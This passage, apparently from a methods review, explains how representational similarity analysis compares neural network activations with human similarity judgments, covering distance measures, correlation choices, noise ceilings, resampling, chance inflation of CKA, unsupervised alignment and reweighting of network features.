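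A drawback of centering is that the distance between two items then depends on which other items are in the set. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average of 5,000 nouns. If a study includes only colors, centering removes whatever all the colors share, and adding fifty animals would change every cosine distance between colors. Singh and Chopra's method has no centering step, so their distances are subject to the distortion in the example.

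A few directions can still dominate after centering. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) identifies, in a speech model, "rogue" dimensions whose values are so large and variable that they dominate the cosines. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* covers 21 language models. In some of them, two directions accounted for 98 percent of the variance at the layer studied, even though the vectors had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. In such cases, a high RSA score might depend on only one or two directions. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) checks for this by removing the directions with the most variance and recomputing the score.

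It's not clear that researchers should always remove the mean and the strongest directions from a network's activations. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), earlier work found that in word vectors these encode a word's frequency more than its meaning, which is a good reason to remove them. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that concentrating activity in a few directions may help models generalize. A score is therefore more convincing if it holds both with and without the correction.

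### What the RDM discards and what it keeps

If we rotate or reflect the whole set of points about the origin, all Euclidean and cosine distances stay the same. Renumbering the units is a special case of such a transformation. It doesn't change correlation distance either, but some other rotations and reflections do. In the earlier example, reversing the sign of the second unit raises the correlation distance between x and z from 0 to 0.02.

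Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, note that for brains this kind of analysis leaves out which neuron does what, where the neurons are, and whether a few neurons or many carry a feature. They consider this an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the level of description the researcher is interested in. It is mostly an advantage for a comparison with human ratings, which have no individual units to match with the network's.

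However, the RDM also preserves properties that may be irrelevant, above all the scale of each feature and the number of units that carry it. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, so scaling a feature by c and carrying it on m identical units instead of one multiplies its contribution to the distance by mc².

Suppose one unit encodes hue (0 for red, 1 for green) and another encodes lightness (0 for dark, 1 for light). The Euclidean distance from light red is then 1 to both dark red and light green. If we replace the lightness unit with nine copies and divide each copy's outgoing weights by nine, the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network's output doesn't change. But light red is now 3 away from dark red and still 1 away from light green. If we had copied the hue unit instead, light red would be 3 away from light green and 1 away from dark red.

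The central difficulty for RSA in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) is that two networks can have the same features in different numbers of copies, which can make their RDMs arbitrarily different. A linear mapping avoids this problem because its weights can compensate for the extra copies. The contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that solve hard tasks should resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for networks without redundant units. If two such networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and a linear mapping relates their activity at two successive layers, then their individual units also match, apart from scale. The proof doesn't extend to raw RSA scores, because those depend on how many copies of each feature a network has.

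Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks with one hidden layer. They studied a large family of changes that leave a network's function intact, and showed that these changes affect the activations in only three ways: they add features, duplicate them or rescale them. An added feature can be a unit that the output ignores because its outgoing weight is zero. For common units such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive input on unchanged, the table of inner products between items becomes

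HᵀH = Σ γₗ fₗfₗᵀ + Σ γₖ uₖuₖᵀ,

where H contains the activity of every unit for every item. Each f lists a necessary feature's values over the items, and each u does the same for an added one. The weights γ can take any positive values without affecting the network's output.

With enough extra units, these weights can produce almost any geometry. If the inputs are sufficiently independent, as is usual when there are fewer images than pixels, then for any reference table, some version of the network will have a correlation with it as close to +1 as we like, and another will have one as close to −1. For 96 images, 4,559 units beyond the minimum are enough.

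But these extreme cases were constructed, and ordinary training may never produce them. Theiss and colleagues also show that the freedom largely disappears among the versions with the smallest total squared weights. Under certain conditions, these versions contain no superfluous features, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training methods penalize large weights, which pushes networks toward these versions but doesn't guarantee that they reach them. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) reports, however, that when the stimuli have symmetries, training can keep changing a network's similarity matrix by moving the network between codes that work equally well.

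So a network with a low RSA score may still have the features people use, only in different proportions. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing the redundant part of the geometry before comparing networks, which makes sense for finding out which features two systems share. It's less clear that the proportions are irrelevant to the implementation claim, because people's color space consists of distances, and the proportions determine the distances. This depends on whether the later layers respond to the nine copies as nine or, as in the example, cancel them out.

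### Which distance is psychologically meaningful?

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues make a more general objection in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), a review of research that uses large pretrained models to study the mind. Connecting a model to human data requires what they call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which quantity in the model corresponds to which human measurement. One such hypothesis is that distances between activations can stand in for people's judgments. Researchers have used it to predict how typical of its category people consider an item, and how the difference between two numbers affects the way people compare them.

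Shah and colleagues argue that the chosen distance may not correspond to anything psychological. Networks are trained to predict words or label images, which doesn't require the cosine between two hidden states to behave like a similarity rating. The result also depends on the layer, on how the model splits words into tokens, and on whether a category's vector comes from its name or from an average over its members. A strong fit under one set of choices may disappear under another. They conclude that a match should always be attributed to the model and a linking hypothesis together, not to the model alone.

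With 32 layers, four types of context and three distances, two of which give different results with and without centering, a researcher can compute 640 different RDMs for the same words. Some of them will probably fit the human judgments better than others by chance.

There can be independent reasons for choosing a particular distance measure. For example, many language models normalize each vector before the next step processes it, which is an argument for ignoring length. But they also multiply each unit by a learned factor at that point, so plain cosine distance isn't quite what the next step responds to. Shah and colleagues recommend testing a model on a wider range of related findings, especially those that distinguish between theories. If a distance chosen for one set of judgments also predicts new judgments, the researcher has evidence for the linking hypothesis as well as for the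 model.

### Asking the model for ratings

A researcher can avoid choosing a distance by prompting a language model to rate how similar two colors are, then analyzing its ratings in the same way as human ratings. Singh and Chopra point out that earlier work recovered the color wheel and the pitch spiral from models' answers this way. The method also works for commercial models whose activations are inaccessible.

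Shah and colleagues treat prompting as a separate linking hypothesis with its own weaknesses. Answers can change with the wording or format of the question, and some models are biased toward answering yes. Models also sometimes give answers that aren't among the response options, and Schiekiera and colleagues had to repeat some forced-choice questions up to five times to get valid answers.

Only distances between activations are direct evidence about activation space. A model's answer depends on all its layers together, and it can rate orange as similar to red because its training text often describes them that way, even if no layer places the two colors close together. Tests of answers and tests of activations can disagree considerably within a single model, as with the correlation of only .43 between forced choices and hidden states. If a model's ratings match people's, its answers follow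 the psychological space, but the researcher still has to test whether any layer has the same geometry.

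## Scoring the match between the two matrices

The reference RDM and the model RDM cover the same pairs of items. A researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. A correlation such as 0.7 means little until the researcher knows the correlation expected by chance and the highest correlation a perfect model could reach.

### Three correlations

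Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the entries of the reference RDM, and b₁, b₂ and so on those of the model RDM. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₖ − ā)² Σ(bₖ − b̄)²].

Pearson's correlation equals 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line when we plot one list against the other. Adding a constant to either list makes no difference, which suits ratings because a rating scale has no natural zero. Pearson's correlation is appropriate when equal steps in rating correspond to equal steps in distance. If similarity ratings follow Shepard's exponential curve, they don't meet this condition, so a network with exactly the right distances would score below 1.

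Spearman's correlation replaces each entry with its rank in the list and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Any steadily rising relationship gives a 1, so it fits when the researcher trusts only the order of the dissimilarities. Kendall's correlation also uses only the order. It takes every two entries and checks whether both lists put them the same way round:

τ = (C − D) / [m(m − 1)/2],

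where m is the number of entries, C counts the agreements and D the disagreements. This version, called τ-a, counts a tie as neither.

This example uses the same four colors with new invented ratings. In a network layer with two units, red is at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0), green at (3, 4) and blue at (0, 4), which are the corners of a rectangle. The last column adds a third unit, whose activation is 0 for red and green and 12 for orange and blue.

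| Pair | People | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 3 | 12.4 |
| green–blue | 3 | 3 | 12.4 |
| orange–green | 5 | 4 | 12.6 |
| red–blue | 6 | 4 | 12.6 |
| red–green | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *Pearson* | | 0.98 | −0.83 |
| *Spearman* | | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| *Kendall (τ-a)* | | 0.80 | −0.27 |

With two units, no two pairs are in the wrong order, but the rectangle has three ties where people's ratings have none. If we distorted the rectangle very slightly to break each tie at random, the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.91 on average, while the average τ-a would stay at 0.80. Spearman's correlation would therefore give an unfair advantage to a simple hypothesis that predicts many ties, such as "warm colors are all alike and cool colors are all alike", when a researcher compares it with a network.

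Adding the third unit turns an excellent score into a negative one, although the first two units respond exactly as before. A later layer that ignored the third unit would still receive the same rectangle. A poor score therefore shows that the layer as a whole lacks people's geometry, but some of its units may still have it. Reweighting the units before computing distances can reveal that geometry.

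The choice of correlation can also change which of two models scores higher. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses to 200 stimuli from a known set of 20 features, then built a rival set by replacing five of them. They ran this 1,000 times and counted how often each method scored the true set higher. When the responses were a weighted sum of the features, ordinary regression identified the true set more often than RSA with correlation distance and Spearman's correlation, but not more often than the same RSA with Pearson's. Gao and colleagues also stress that a method can give low scores and still rank two models correctly.

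### Shuffling the labels

To test whether a correlation of 0.96 could arise by chance, the researcher keeps the network's four points where they are and reassigns the color names in all 24 possible ways. Four of these assignments give a correlation of 0.96, eight give 0.48, eight give −0.48 and four give −0.96. A random assignment would therefore match as well as the real one in 4 of 24 cases, so p is about 0.17. With only four points, even a correlation of 0.96 is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

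Shuffling the six distances instead of the four names would be a mistake. Of the 720 orders of the distances, 8 do as well as the real one, which would give a p of 0.011. But most of those 720 orders can't occur when names move between points, because each point takes part in three distances. The same dependence exists in larger tables. With 96 images, changing the activity pattern of one image changes 95 of the 4,560 entries. A standard significance test would treat all 4,560 entries as independent, so its p-value would be far too small.

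One of the four best assignments is the true one. The other three swap the colors in pairs: red with orange and green with blue, red with blue and orange with green, or red with green and orange with blue. The four assignments correspond to the ways of flipping or turning a rectangle so that it lands on itself, and all of them leave the model RDM unchanged. The network's geometry therefore doesn't determine which corner is red. RSA doesn't require this information from the geometry because the researcher supplies the names.

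### The noise ceiling

Suppose ten observers each rate every pair, and any two of their RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.4. If each RDM is rescaled to have the same mean and spread, the average of the ten has the highest possible average correlation with them, 0.68. This is the upper bound of the noise ceiling. It is too high because the averaged RDM includes each observer's own random errors, which no model could predict.

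For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each observer's table with the mean of the other nine, which gives 0.59. This is slightly too strict, because a mean of nine observers is still a noisy estimate of what they have in common. A perfect model should land between the two. If all S observers correlate with each other at r, the bounds are

upper = √[(1 + (S − 1)r) / S]

lower = r / √[(1 + (S − 2)r) / (S − 1)].

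With 100 observers, the two values are nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.64. A network that scores 0.55 against such observers explains 30 percent of the variance in a typical person's ratings, which is about three quarters of the variance that any model could explain.

The ceiling is higher when the target is the averaged table instead of the individual ones, because averaging reduces noise. If random halves of the data correlate at h, a perfect model should correlate with the full average at about √[2h / (1 + h)]. For the photographs that Marjieh and colleagues used, the halves correlated at .89 for animals and .59 for fruits, so the ceilings are about .97 and .86. A score of .80 would therefore be further below the ceiling for animals than for fruits.

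Reaching the ceiling is weaker evidence if people differ in lasting ways, because the calculation treats every disagreement between observers as noise. In an earlier example, half of the observers judged colored shapes only by color and half only by shape. The averaged table correlates at 0.5 with each observer, and no other table can do better on average, so the upper bound is 0.5. A network with the averaged geometry would reach that bound without having any observer's psychological space.

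### Resampling people and items

Researchers usually want a conclusion about color in general, not about the 93 colors and the particular people in an experiment. To estimate how much a score might change with other people, they can use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new group of the same size from the original one, with some people repeated and others left out, recomputing the score, and doing this many times. If they resample only people, however, the result applies only to those 93 colors. A network might do well on them because the set happens to include many bright reds.

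Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore resample the items as well. Some items then appear twice in the new table, and an item's dissimilarity to its own copy is zero in both RDMs. They leave out these entries, which would artificially inflate the agreement between the RDMs.

Resampling people and items together has a less obvious problem. The true variance of a score has three parts, which come from the choice of people, the choice of items, and the noise in the measurements. The simple double bootstrap counts the noise three times. Resampling people already brings the noise in, resampling items brings it in again, and the combination adds it once more. Schütt and colleagues correct for this with

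corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_items) − V_both,

where each V is the variance that one bootstrap gives. If people contribute 1, items 4 and noise 2, the true variance is 7. The bootstraps return 3 for people, 6 for items and 11 for both, and the formula gives 2 × 9 − 11 = 7. Without the correction, the error bars are too wide, and researchers would miss real differences between networks.

### Fitting the points and comparing neighbors

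A correlation gives one number for the whole table and doesn't show which items fit badly. Procrustes alignment does. It needs coordinates for both systems, so the researcher first makes a map of the judgments with MDS. The method then looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings the network's points Y as close as possible to the map's points X:

minimize ‖X − YQ‖²,

where the double bars stand for the sum of all squared coordinates. Most versions first move both sets to a common center, and some also rescale one of them.

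The six distances in the earlier map of the four colors, with orange at (0, 0), red at (2, 0), green at (0, 5) and blue at (3.5, 5), are in the same order as the new ratings. To fit the rectangle to this map, we reflect the rectangle, rotate it by 6 degrees and enlarge it by 14 percent. The fitted rectangle accounts for 96 percent of the spread of the map. Green is 0.1 units from its position on the map, but red is 0.8 units away. In a real study, a gap like red's would be a reason to examine how the network handles red. The map could also be at fault, since many arrangements of four points fit these ratings equally well.

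A different kind of measure ignores the larger distances altogether. For each item i, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbors in each space and calculates the share that the two spaces have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

In the rectangle, with k = 1, red's nearest neighbor is orange and green's is blue, as they are for people, so the overlap is 100 percent. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or one third. When the third unit is included, red's nearest neighbor is green and the overlap falls to zero.

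Neighbor overlap has the advantage of not using the distances between very different items, which are the least reliable in human data. But it tests less of the implementation claim, because two spaces can give every item the same neighbors and still differ in their relative distances. For example, green could be twice as far from red as orange is in one space and five times as far in the other.

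### Chance scores that grow with the network

That difference between neighbors and distances is central to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a study of how far these scores can be trusted. It reexamines Huh and colleagues' 2024 claim that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks get larger, even when one network processes images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two ways in which size alone can raise the scores.

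The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Many studies compare networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses tables of inner products instead of distances:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the mean-centered activations, with one row per item. Suppose both layers contain nothing but independent random numbers. The inner product of an item with itself grows in proportion to the number of units d, but the inner product of two different items grows only with √d. In a wide layer the diagonal dominates, so the tables of any two wide layers look alike. The score comes out at roughly d/(n + d) for n items. For 96 images and layers of 4,096 units, that is 0.98 for two layers that have nothing to do with each other.

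The inflation also occurs when the match is real but partial. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items and a fixed degree of shared signal, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. CKA is also inflated when two unrelated networks with random weights process the same inputs. Neighbor overlap is barely affected, because its chance level depends on k and n but not on d. With ten neighbors and 1,024 items, that chance level is about 0.01.

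Depth can also inflate the score. Researchers often don't know which layer to compare, so they try all of them and report the best score. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most proportional to √(log M) for M comparisons. In their simulations with random data, the best CKA score was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

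Their correction for both problems is to shuffle, much as with the four colors:

1. Shuffle the items of one network and recompute the score. Repeat this a few hundred times.
2. Find the threshold τ that the score exceeds in no more than 5 percent of cases when the items don't correspond.
3. Rescale the observed score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1: corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

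The correction turns an observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40 into 0.33. If the researcher reports the best score from many layers, they must also apply each shuffle to every layer and use the best score from that shuffle in the comparison. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the score somewhat inflated.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They then asked how strongly each measure rose with the capability of the language model:

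| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the growth in global agreement thus disappeared, but the growth in shared neighborhoods remained. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern. The models did not agree on the exact distances between close neighbors. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances gave raw scores near 1, which fell to about zero after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

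"Vanished" refers only to the trend with capability. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, on both global and local measures. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is weaker than 0.86 but still well above zero, so it is less clear evidence against global convergence than the result for the version of CKA that dropped to −0.01.

Wide layers are no reason to distrust an RSA score. The appendix reports that RSA's chance level stays near zero however wide the layers are, which makes sense because RSA leaves out the diagonal, and correlating the remaining entries removes any rise they all share. The depth problem does affect RSA, as it affects any score with fixed limits. Testing a match between people and the best of 32 layers therefore requires the corrected shuffle, which reassigns the color names in the reference RDM and chooses the best layer again each time. Gröger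 and colleagues don't report how RSA changes with capability, so we don't know whether it would follow the global measures or the neighborhood measures. They also compared networks only with each other, so their results don't directly show how well any network matches people.

The shuffle assumes all items are interchangeable. If half of them are animals and half are tools, a network that separates the two groups will score higher than nearly every shuffle, even if it arranges the items within each group at random. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups in such cases. The test then shows whether the network and the observers also agree about similarities within the groups.

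### Matching without labels

RSA assumes that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. A stricter test removes the names and asks whether the distances alone are enough to put them back. With four colors we could try all 24 assignments, but 93 colors have about 10¹⁴⁴. Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport searches for a good assignment instead. It minimizes

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l, where D and D′ are the two RDMs and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which item i in one corresponds to item k in the other. The sum is small if, whenever i goes with k and j goes with l, the distance between i and j is close to that between k and l. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers run it hundreds of times from different starting points and keep the solution with the smallest sum. Only then do they look at the names and count how many items ended up with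 their true counterparts.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used this method on 93 colors. They had ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate every pair from the colors' hex codes, and calculated distances in two standard color spaces, RGB and LAB. These are the results of comparing each table with that of the people with typical vision:

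| Compared table | Spearman correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB distances and GPT-4's ratings correlate about equally well with people's ratings, but the search found the right partner for 85 of the 93 colors with GPT-4 and for only 4 with LAB. Random matching would get about one right (1.1 percent). This is good evidence that GPT-4's ratings follow people's in fine detail and don't simply reproduce LAB distances. GPT-3.5 matched few colors exactly but tended to pair each color with a similar one.

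A year later, in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people with each other. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical color vision, aligned the groups' color spaces without labels, and repeated this 20 times. On average, the alignment matched 51 percent of the colors to their exact counterparts, and for 94 percent the true counterpart was among the five best candidates. The exact-match rate was 57 percent between groups of color-blind people, but only 3.8 percent between a color-blind group and a group with typical vision. In one such mixed comparison, the two tables had a Pearson correlation of 0.66, yet the alignment matched only one of 93 colors correctly. Kawakita and colleagues suspect that a local difference is the cause, since greens and reds lie close together in the color-blind groups' space.

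The 51 percent match between people is not a ceiling for GPT-4, which matches people at 91.4 percent. The GPT-4 figure comes from a comparison with the average of all 426 people, while the human figure comes from groups of 128, whose averages are noisier. The two studies also estimated the tables in different ways.

High correlations without item-by-item matches also occur outside color. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people judged materials by sight and also described them in words. The two resulting spaces aligned by broad category but not stimulus by stimulus. RSA can't easily distinguish alignment by category from alignment by stimulus, because matching the categories already reproduces most of the large and small distances.

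A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may mean that the two spaces differ or only that one of them is nearly symmetrical. The rectangle has four equally good assignments, and three of them give every color the wrong name, so the search could return no correct matches for a network with a correlation of 0.96. Twelve hues evenly spaced around a circle would have 24 equally good assignments, since we can turn or flip the circle without changing any distance. In the 2025 study's simulations, matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance even though the correlations were all about 0.7.

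Kawakita and colleagues treat a match without labels as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same color experiences, and they explicitly decline to infer experiences in language models from it. The GPT-4 result has a more immediate limit as evidence for the implementation claim, because the researchers had no access to the model's activations and the 91.4 percent describes only its answers.

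## Tests with natural objects

Photographs of objects are a harder test of the implementation claim than color patches, because nobody knows in advance which dimensions people use to compare objects such as a zebra and a teapot. One early comparison of this kind used brains instead of artificial networks.

### Judgments and the visual cortex

*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) compared people's judgments with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds selectively to objects. Sixteen observers arranged 96 photographs of isolated objects on a screen by similarity. A scanner measured four people's brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Mur and colleagues calculated correlation distances across the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly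 to images.

The two averaged tables had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.39, but no other visual region and none of the computational models tested came closer to the judgments. Both tables separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from bodies. There was also some agreement within groups, with a correlation of 0.34 for pairs of animate objects and 0.19 for pairs of inanimate ones. For mixed pairs, such as a face and a stop sign, the correlation was −0.16, so the IT table didn't match the judgments about which animate objects are most like which inanimate ones.

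The observers also made distinctions that were weak in IT. The divisions between humans and other animals and between natural and artificial objects each explained significantly more of the judgments than of the IT distances. Overall, human IT resembled monkey IT more than it resembled human judgments. Mur and colleagues suggest that IT represents the distinctions that matter to all primates, and that other brain systems add those particular to humans. If that is right, IT alone doesn't contain the whole psychological space, and a network could match IT closely but the judgments poorly. However, each voxel averages over many neurons, so IT may represent distinctions that the scanner didn't detect.

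### Raw and reweighted networks

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) made one of the first detailed comparisons between image networks and human similarity judgments. They used six sets of 120 photographs and collected ten ratings for every pair within a set, 428,400 in total. The networks were image classifiers from the early and mid-2010s, trained to sort the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 categories. The best match came from VGG, whose last hidden layer has 4,096 units.

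Peterson and colleagues measured the similarity of two images by the inner product of their activations, which means multiplying the two activities of each unit and adding up the results. They then gave each unit a weight:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ, or in matrix form S = FWFᵀ,

where fᵢₖ is the activity of unit k for image i, and W has the weights on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A weight of 0 removes a unit, and a large weight makes it count for more. Researchers can apply the same weights to squared distances, much like the attention weights described earlier. In the invented three-unit color layer from the previous section, weights of 1, 1 and 0 change the Pearson correlation with people's ratings from −0.83 to 0.98.

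With 4,096 weights and only 7,140 pairs, an unrestricted fit would also pick up the noise in the ratings. Peterson and colleagues therefore minimized

Σ (hᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ wₖ²,

where hᵢⱼ is the average human rating and λ sets the penalty for large weights. They chose λ by cross-validation. This means dividing the pairs into six parts, fitting the weights to five of them, predicting the ratings in the sixth, and repeating the process until every part has served as the test. These are the proportions of variance that VGG explained:

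| Image set | Human reliability | Unchanged | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reweighted, tested on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Reweighting raised the average from 0.37 to 0.68, but this overstates how well the weights generalize. Splitting the data by pairs allows the same photograph of a zebra to appear in both training and test pairs, so the weights can fit that particular photograph. When Peterson and colleagues kept the test images out of training, the average was 0.49, so only about two fifths of the improvement remained.

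They describe the reweighted fits as close to human reliability, and for furniture and mixed objects the fits are slightly above it. But matching that reliability doesn't make a fit perfect. The reliabilities for animals, fruits and vegetables are almost the same as the correlations between random halves of the ratings that Marjieh and colleagues reported for such sets. If the reliabilities are correlations of this kind, the noise ceiling for the full average is higher, and a perfect model could explain 79 percent of the variance for furniture and 95 percent for animals.

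### Did the fitting find the space or build it?

If a match appears only after fitting, the network may already have contained the psychological space, or the researcher may have built that space from the network's features.

One argument for the first view is that weights on single units can't create a distinction that no unit makes. When Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features before fitting, the explained variance never exceeded 1 percent. They also compare the weights to attention. VGG was trained to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, whereas someone rating fruits can concentrate on the few features that vary among fruits. The scale of a feature can also be partly arbitrary, as Theiss and colleagues showed for simpler networks, and correcting an arbitrary scale need not misrepresent what the network computes.

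A second experiment supports this view with new images and a different task. Peterson and colleagues used a computer to sort the new photographs into two, three or four clusters, and asked 2,880 people to learn the clusters as categories. People learned more accurately when the clusters came from VGG's reweighted similarities than from its original ones. For older, hand-designed image features, reweighting made the categories harder to learn. So reweighting doesn't always help, and VGG's features must have contained something the older ones lacked.

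However, the weights rarely worked outside the set they were fitted to. Weights fitted to animals explained 2 percent of the variance for furniture, and every transfer did worse than leaving VGG unchanged. People may attend differently to each kind of object, which could explain this, but only if something besides the ratings determines the weights. Peterson and colleagues do report that weights fitted to five sets predict the sixth well, explaining 53 to 63 percent of the variance. But the 63 percent for fruits is higher than the 53 percent they obtained by fitting to fruits directly, which is hard to explain.

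The weights could also be negative. A negative weight makes two images less similar when they share a feature. Stretching the activation space cannot have this effect, so the fitted similarities may not correspond to distances in any version of VGG's space.

Later studies often use a full matrix of weights, which can mix units as well as stretch them. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted such matrices to THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people among photographs of 1,854 objects. They tested several networks, including CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions. To check how much of CLIP's own geometry survived, they used 50,000 other photographs. After a plain fit, only 12.2 percent of these had the same nearest neighbor as before. Adding a penalty for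 changing the neighborhoods raised this to 76.3 percent and made the match with people only marginally worse. We therefore can't tell from a good fitted score whether the network's own geometry is largely intact, but in this case matching people didn't require destroying it.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether fitted scores can identify the right network when the answer is known. They fitted a full matrix to the THINGS choices for each of 20 vision networks. One fitted network then generated artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. Next, they fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked which one predicted new choices best. Even with 4.2 million artificial choices, the network that had generated them came first less than 80 percent of the time. With 100,000, which is more typical of an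 experiment, it came first less than half the time.

Fitting moved every network's geometry toward the human one, and networks whose geometry moved far were especially hard to identify. More restricted fits made the right network easier to identify but predicted people's real choices less well. Avitan and Golan also point out that in real studies the true model, the human mind, isn't among the candidates.

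A fit can also fail on new data. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reports features reweighted to fit brain responses to some scenes. It compares them with features that had gone through the same reduction without the brain data. The reweighted features matched the brain better in only 1 of 16 cases.

A successful fit is good evidence that a network's features contain the information needed to construct people's distances, but much weaker evidence that the network has those distances, because the weights are fitted to the human data. The fit is more convincing if its weights also predict judgments of quite different images.

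### Networks trained on people's judgments

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test and a newer set of judgments, the Levels dataset. In it, 473 people picked the odd one out from triplets of images. Some triplets showed three different categories of object, some showed three images of one category, and others showed two images of one category and one of another. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

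| Triplet | Agreement between people | Networks before training on judgments | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| One category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two of one category, one of another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before the extra training, the networks were good at recognizing that two images belonged to the same category, which many had been trained to do. They were much worse at capturing relations between categories. In one network, for example, images of lizards lay close to images of some plants and fruits that shared their textures, colors or backgrounds.

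Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation of a large network, SigLIP, to the THINGS choices. They then used the transformed network to generate answers to about 10 million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks, adjusting their internal weights, to reproduce those answers. Adjusting the weights changes the activations themselves, not just how a researcher compares them. This training moved the activations for lizards closer to those for other animals.

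The networks had to match the most common of five people's answers, while agreement between people was measured by comparing one person with the other four. A network that always gives the typical answer can therefore score higher than a typical person, so scores above the agreement between people aren't superhuman.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the networks on Peterson's photographs, which makes it possible to compare what a linear transformation and further training each achieve. These are Spearman correlations with people's ratings of the mixed objects:

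| Network and its original training | Unchanged | Linear transformation | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, category labels | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2, images only | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP, images with text | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The linear transformations were fitted to the THINGS choices, not to these ratings, so they had to generalize to new images and a new task. For SigLIP, the transformation improved the match to the ratings almost as much as further training did. Its features must therefore already have contained most of the information needed to reproduce the judgments, even though its original distances didn't reflect them well. For ViT-B, the transformation helped little, and most of the match appeared only after further training had changed the network. Whether fitting reveals a space the network already had or creates a new one thus seems to depend on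 the network.

Transformations carried over less well to similarities within a single category, such as between two animals. They raised SigLIP's average correlation for Peterson's other five sets from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowered DINOv2's from 0.46 to 0.45. This isn't surprising, because most THINGS triplets contain three quite different objects.

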